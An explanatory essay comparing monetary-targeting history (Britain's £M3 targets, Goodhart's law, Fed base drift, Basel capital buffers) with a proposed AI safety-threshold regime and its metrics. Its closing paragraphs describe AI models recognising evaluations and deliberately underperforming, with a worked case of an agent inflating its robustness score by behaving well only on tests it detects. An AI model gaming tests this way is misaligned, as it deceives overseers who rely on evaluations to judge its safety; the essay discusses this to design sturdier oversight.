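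The rule had an indicator and a range but no fixed response. If £M3 left its range, the authorities had to change interest rates or other policies, or give a credible reason for doing nothing. Jeremy Bray, a member of parliament with a doctorate in mathematics, proposed an equation that would give the path of interest rates needed to bring £M3 back, but officials evaded his proposal. They had no usable model of how money affected output and inflation, and the Bank's researchers had reported in 1977 that they had not found a simple equation for the demand for M3.

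Charles Goodhart, the Bank's adviser on monetary policy, still favoured targets. He thought that politicians almost always wanted to delay raising interest rates, for instance until after a party conference, and that a published target would help counter this bias. The same argument supports setting an AI threshold before there is a launch date.

The table uses figures from *Monetary Targeting* (Argy, Brennan and Stevens, 1989), which compares nine countries. The table leaves out 1982, when the authorities kept £M3 under reasonable control.

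| Target year | Range for M3 or £M3 | Actual growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 9–13% | 7.3% | Below |
| 1977 | 9–13% | 15.4% | Above |
| 1978 | 8–12% | 11.4% | Within |
| 1979 | 8–12% | 10.3% | Within |
| 1980 | 7–11% | 20.0% | Above |
| 1981 | 6–10% | 14.6% | Above |
| 1983 | 7–11% | 10.0% | Within |
| 1984 | 6–10% | 12.3% | Above |
| 1985 | 5–9% | 13.6% | Above |
| 1986 | 11–15% | 20.7% | Above |

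For 1979, Hotson gives a range of 7–11%, which the outcome also met.

The worst miss came just after Margaret Thatcher's government had made its firmest commitment. In March 1980, it announced that the target range for £M3 growth would fall from 7–11% to 4–8% over the following three years. £M3 then grew by 20%, but the government cut interest rates by three percentage points before the end of the year. The pound had risen sharply and industry was in a deep recession, both signs that policy was already tight. Inflation fell even as £M3 overshot again in 1981.

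In the British case, people had good reason to relax the rule, because the indicator gave a false alarm and following it would have meant higher interest rates during a recession. For an AI developer, following a false alarm usually means delaying a release, which is easier to reverse, so this case only partly supports giving developers the same freedom.

### Business that moved outside the measured total

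The authorities analysed £M3 with an accounting identity:

change in £M3 = government borrowing − government bonds sold outside the banks + bank lending in sterling + net flows from abroad

The authorities could also limit the growth of banks' balance sheets directly, through a scheme nicknamed the corset. But borrowers and lenders could avoid it by dealing outside the banks. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, they could also use banks abroad. When the government removed the corset in 1980, business returned to British banks and £M3 rose rapidly.

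This distorts the indicator. Suppose total lending grows by 10% a year, from £100 billion to £110 billion and then to £121 billion. In the first year, £5 billion moves outside the measured total, which therefore grows only 5%, to £105 billion. In the second year, controls end and all the lending returns to the measured total, which rises about 15%, to £121 billion. The indicator understates lending growth in the first year and overstates it in the second.

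The authorities could also improve the figure by "overfunding", which meant selling more bonds than the government needed to cover its borrowing. In the identity, an extra £2 billion of bond sales lowers £M3 by £2 billion even if banks lend as much as before. Overfunding may have restrained spending a little, since a bond is harder to spend than a deposit, but some people inside the Bank doubted that it did much good. Critics also alleged that company treasurers exploited the policy by borrowing through short-term bills and lending the money on at a profit.

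### Goodhart's law

Before Britain published any target, Goodhart had warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* traces this warning, known as Goodhart's law, to a paper published by the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. The paper, reprinted in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), was about Britain's troubled attempt, begun in 1971, to manage money in a new way.

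Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. Suppose bank deposits usually rise with spending because people hold money to spend it. If a central bank restricts deposits, people find other ways to hold and lend money, and deposits no longer track spending. The corset gave them a direct incentive to do this.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog post that reproduces a first-person account apparently by Goodhart, adds that the authority enforcing a target may change its own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, so that it can claim success. A developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to accept a convenient test score.

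By 1986 the financial press was joking about the law. After the government raised the target range to 11–15%, The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) predicted that £M3 would become reliable again because nobody would pay attention to such a ludicrous target. £M3 overshot that range too, by more than five percentage points. That October the government dropped £M3 as a target and kept a much narrower measure, M0.

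Using several indicators had not solved the problem. In 1983, the government applied the 7–11% range to three measures of money. £M3 grew 10.0%, within the range, but the narrower M1 grew 14.1% and a measure broader than £M3 grew 12.6%. The rule didn't specify which result mattered most, so the people applying it had more discretion than they would have had with one indicator.

The choice of indicator could also shift power between institutions. When the Bank proposed adding M1 in 1977, a Treasury official objected that this would give the Bank "a much stronger say in interest rate policy".

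### Base drift in the United States

A central bank can also loosen its policy without raising the target range. Broaddus and Goodfriend explain in *Base Drift and the Longer Run Growth of M1* how this happened at the US Federal Reserve. Each year the Fed set a range for the growth of M1, mainly cash and deposits people could spend by cheque. It measured that growth from the level M1 had reached, even if M1 had overshot the previous target.

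Suppose the target is 4–8% growth in both years. The midpoint for the end of the first year is $500 billion, but the money supply reaches $520 billion. The table shows what the Fed would aim for in the second year.

| | Start from the old midpoint | Start from the actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $500 billion | $520 billion |
| Midpoint after 6% growth | $530 billion | $551 billion |
| Range after 4–8% growth | $520–540 billion | $541–562 billion |

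If the money supply now grows by 6%, it reaches $551 billion. The Fed can report that it hit the midpoint, although the total is $11 billion above the top of the range without the reset. Returning to the original path would require holding second-year growth to 1.9%, which might be painful.

Broaddus and Goodfriend estimate that by the end of 1984 M1 was $57.3 billion higher than it would have been if the Fed had hit the midpoint of every target range, a difference equal to about a quarter of M1's growth since 1975. The estimate is hypothetical, because the Fed might have chosen other ranges if it had met its earlier ones. They argue that resetting the base for each new range weakened the Fed's incentive to hit its target, because it would not have to make up for a miss later.

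Milton Friedman compared the Fed to a marksman who paints the target after he shoots. But there is a case for some drift, which the economist Carl Walsh makes in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Base Drift* (1986). He starts from the identity

M × V = P × Q

where M is the money supply, V is the number of times each dollar changes hands in a year, P is the price level and Q is output. If V falls permanently by 5%, M has to rise by about 5.3% to support the same spending at the same prices. V did fall by about 5% in the first half of 1985, and the Fed reset its base that July. A central bank that insisted on the old path would have made policy too tight.

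If the fall in V is temporary, resetting the base makes its effect on the price level permanent. Nobody can be sure at the time whether a change is temporary or permanent. Walsh cites evidence that most yearly changes were permanent, so he expects frequent adjustments, though not automatic ones. Broaddus and Goodfriend would start from the old midpoint unless there was conclusive evidence of a permanent change. They would also replace the usual wedge-shaped range, which is narrow at the start of the year, with a band of constant width, so that the Fed could correct an earlier miss gradually.

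Their default suits safety thresholds better. A developer that compares each new model with the last one resets its base in much the same way, which is how "risk creep" arises. Keeping the old base by default forces the developer to justify each change to it. A justified change can be right, as when the Fed accepted the large overshoot of 1982 and inflation stayed low.

### Why the targets lost their authority

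The nine countries set 140 annual targets between 1975 and 1987 and met fewer than half. They overshot four times as often as they undershot, whereas random errors around the middle of a range should be roughly balanced. Argy and colleagues found that technical problems explained only part of this. Central banks had never treated the targets as binding and set them aside when other aims, such as a stable exchange rate, seemed more important. In the Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives*, an official argued that policymakers who ignored the external effects of their decisions risked losing control of the economy.

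Even hitting a target didn't guarantee the intended result. Canada kept M1 growth within or very close to its target range from 1976 to 1981, but inflation still rose to around 10%. Canadian banks then introduced chequing accounts that paid daily interest and fell outside M1. Customers moved their money and M1 growth dropped, so following the target would have meant easing policy while inflation was high. The Bank of Canada couldn't estimate the size of the shift with confidence, so it abandoned the target in 1982. The Fed gave M1 less weight from the same year and dropped it as a target by 1987, after new types of account had made it harder to separate money held for spending from savings.

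Economists still dispute whether money growth failed as an indicator or policymakers never tested it properly. Deregulation and new kinds of account would probably have distorted the measures of money even without targets. Switzerland, which deregulation affected less, came close to its targets for most of the 1980s. This weakens the claim that targeting alone made money growth unreliable as an indicator, though some of the distortion in Britain clearly came from efforts to avoid controls.

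Batini and Nelson put more of the blame on British policymakers, who relied on ineffective controls and on theories that explained inflation without money. *The long road to 1981* similarly describes British authorities as very reluctant to take money targets seriously for much of the 1970s. Ireland (2013) considers it highly debatable whether the Fed ever successfully carried out such a strategy. He defends money growth as a signal, pointing to its sharp slowdown from 2005, before the deep recession. But he also notes that policymakers largely ignored money growth in those years. His example is therefore compatible with Goodhart's law, since an indicator may be informative precisely because nobody is using it for control.

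### A buffer with guided discretion

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators adopted a rule that combines a public indicator with human judgment. The international Basel III standards require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The rule, called the countercyclical buffer, lets national authorities require extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and release it when conditions worsen.

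The main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to national output and the long-run trend of that ratio. Suppose the guide is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Between those values,

guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more, would therefore need $1.25 billion of extra capital.

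The authority doesn't have to follow the guide. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) calls this "guided discretion": the authority must respond publicly to the indicator but makes the final decision itself. It needs that freedom because the gap can't be used to distinguish a dangerous credit boom from harmless growth in the financial system.

Britain's money targets had relied on a similar duty to act or explain. At first, a small group of specialist analysts listened to the Bank's explanations and judged them for themselves. After March 1980, many more journalists began to report the monthly figures. The government was trying to explain its policy over several years, while markets expected it to react to each number. Guided discretion therefore depends on both a duty to explain and an audience that can assess the explanation.

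Bank capital rules also show how firms respond when they help to calculate the indicator. Banks used favourable assumptions in their own models to lower their risk-weighted assets. Suppose a standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, but the bank's own model puts them at $60 billion. Using its own model would reduce a 1.25% buffer from $1.25 billion to $750 million, although the bank's loans are the same. Regulators responded with a floor, which requires banks to use a figure that is at least 72.5% of the standard one. In this example, the bank could still lower its buffer, but only to about $906 million.

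### Mehta's buffers for AI

Mehta would apply this approach to AI systems that developers use internally. Instead of holding more capital, a developer whose system scored badly would have to isolate it more strictly, expand its use more slowly or commission more independent tests. He proposes three metrics:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could spread. It multiplies the effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems.
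- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model. Each hour counts for less if the expert is less independent of the developer or has limited access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and in unfamiliar conditions.

His worked example is a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, which gives

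3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25

The developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the rule uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25 instead. The result doubles to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the agent in the top risk tier.

| Metric | Result | Illustrative mark for the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 or more puts the agent in this tier |
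| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 weighted hours, from 1,680 actual hours | At least 1,000 required |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 required |

The developer would have to stop the agent from writing to its software pipeline until an independent audit, and it couldn't give the agent more users or tools. All the numbers are illustrative, but using upper estimates is a good idea because it penalizes secrecy. A rule based on the central estimate would have left this agent below the top tier.

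The first metric can drift, however, because Mehta measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system built so far. If another developer built one twice as autonomous, the upper estimate of the unchanged agent's autonomy would fall from 0.85 to about 0.43. Its score would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the top tier without becoming any safer. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for monitoring a whole sector, but it repeats the Fed's mistake of moving the base with the outcome. A fixed autonomy scale would avoid this.

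### Trailing measures and sharp cut-offs

Mehta bases the requirements mainly on trailing measures, which cover a recent period of weeks to a few quarters. He worries that a sharp cut-off gives developers a reason to race past it before the stricter rule applies, conceal their progress or time a release to stay just below it. A trailing measure reduces the benefit of a single favourable result on the day of the test.

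Averaging slows the response. If a risk measure stays at 1 for three quarters and then jumps to 5, its four-quarter average is only 2. Mehta therefore makes an exception for any model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, which triggers stricter controls immediately. This brings back a cut-off and some of the incentive to hide or delay a result, but without it, stricter controls would have to wait for the average to rise while a dangerous model was in use.

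For the sector as a whole, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index that would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap. Requirements would tighten when capabilities advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. Anthropic's 2023 rule already required more frequent tests when effective compute grew faster, but Mehta's would also require stronger protections. He thinks a rule that visibly relaxes is more likely to survive changes of government.

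Relaxing requirements makes less sense for AI than for banks. Bank capital absorbs losses, so an authority can let banks use it in a downturn. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous after a year without progress. Fast progress is a good reason to add a safety margin, but the basic safeguards should depend on what the models can do.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

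Mehta lists seven ways his system could fail:

1. The AI industry captures its regulator through lobbying and hiring.
2. The government abuses the reporting system, for instance to coerce developers or demand backdoors.
3. The cost of compliance protects large companies from smaller competitors.
4. Developers move to countries with weaker rules.
5. Strict rules slow useful research or drive work underground.
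6. Developers race towards a threshold or conceal their progress because stricter requirements lie beyond it.
7. Developers improve the three metrics without reducing the risk.

He considers the last the most structurally important. He proposes three remedies from banking: standard tables for the autonomy and reach factors, publishing both the developer's own score and the standard one, and audits with penalties for false reports.

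He also acknowledges that AI lacks conditions that help bank rules work. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no equivalent accounts exist for a model's capabilities. Investors and trading partners continually reassess a bank's risk, while no comparable market assesses the risk of an AI developer. AI can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors less time to judge. A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned system that has spread. Mehta concedes that his ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance, and he wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

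Unlike the money supply, an AI model can recognise when it is being measured, which directly affects the robustness score. Banks and their customers could change their behaviour in response to a rule, but the quantity being measured could not. If the score is the share of tests in which the model behaves safely, Mehta's agent could raise its score from 0.62 to about 0.77, past the 0.75 mark, by recognising 40% of the tests and behaving perfectly in those.

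Mehta cites the evidence that models recognise tests and deliberately underperform as a reason to value independent testers with full access. Such testers are harder for a developer to influence and may notice signs in the model's internal workings that it recognises a test. But the weighted hours measure only the testers' effort, so a model could receive full credit for thorough testing even if it recognised every test.
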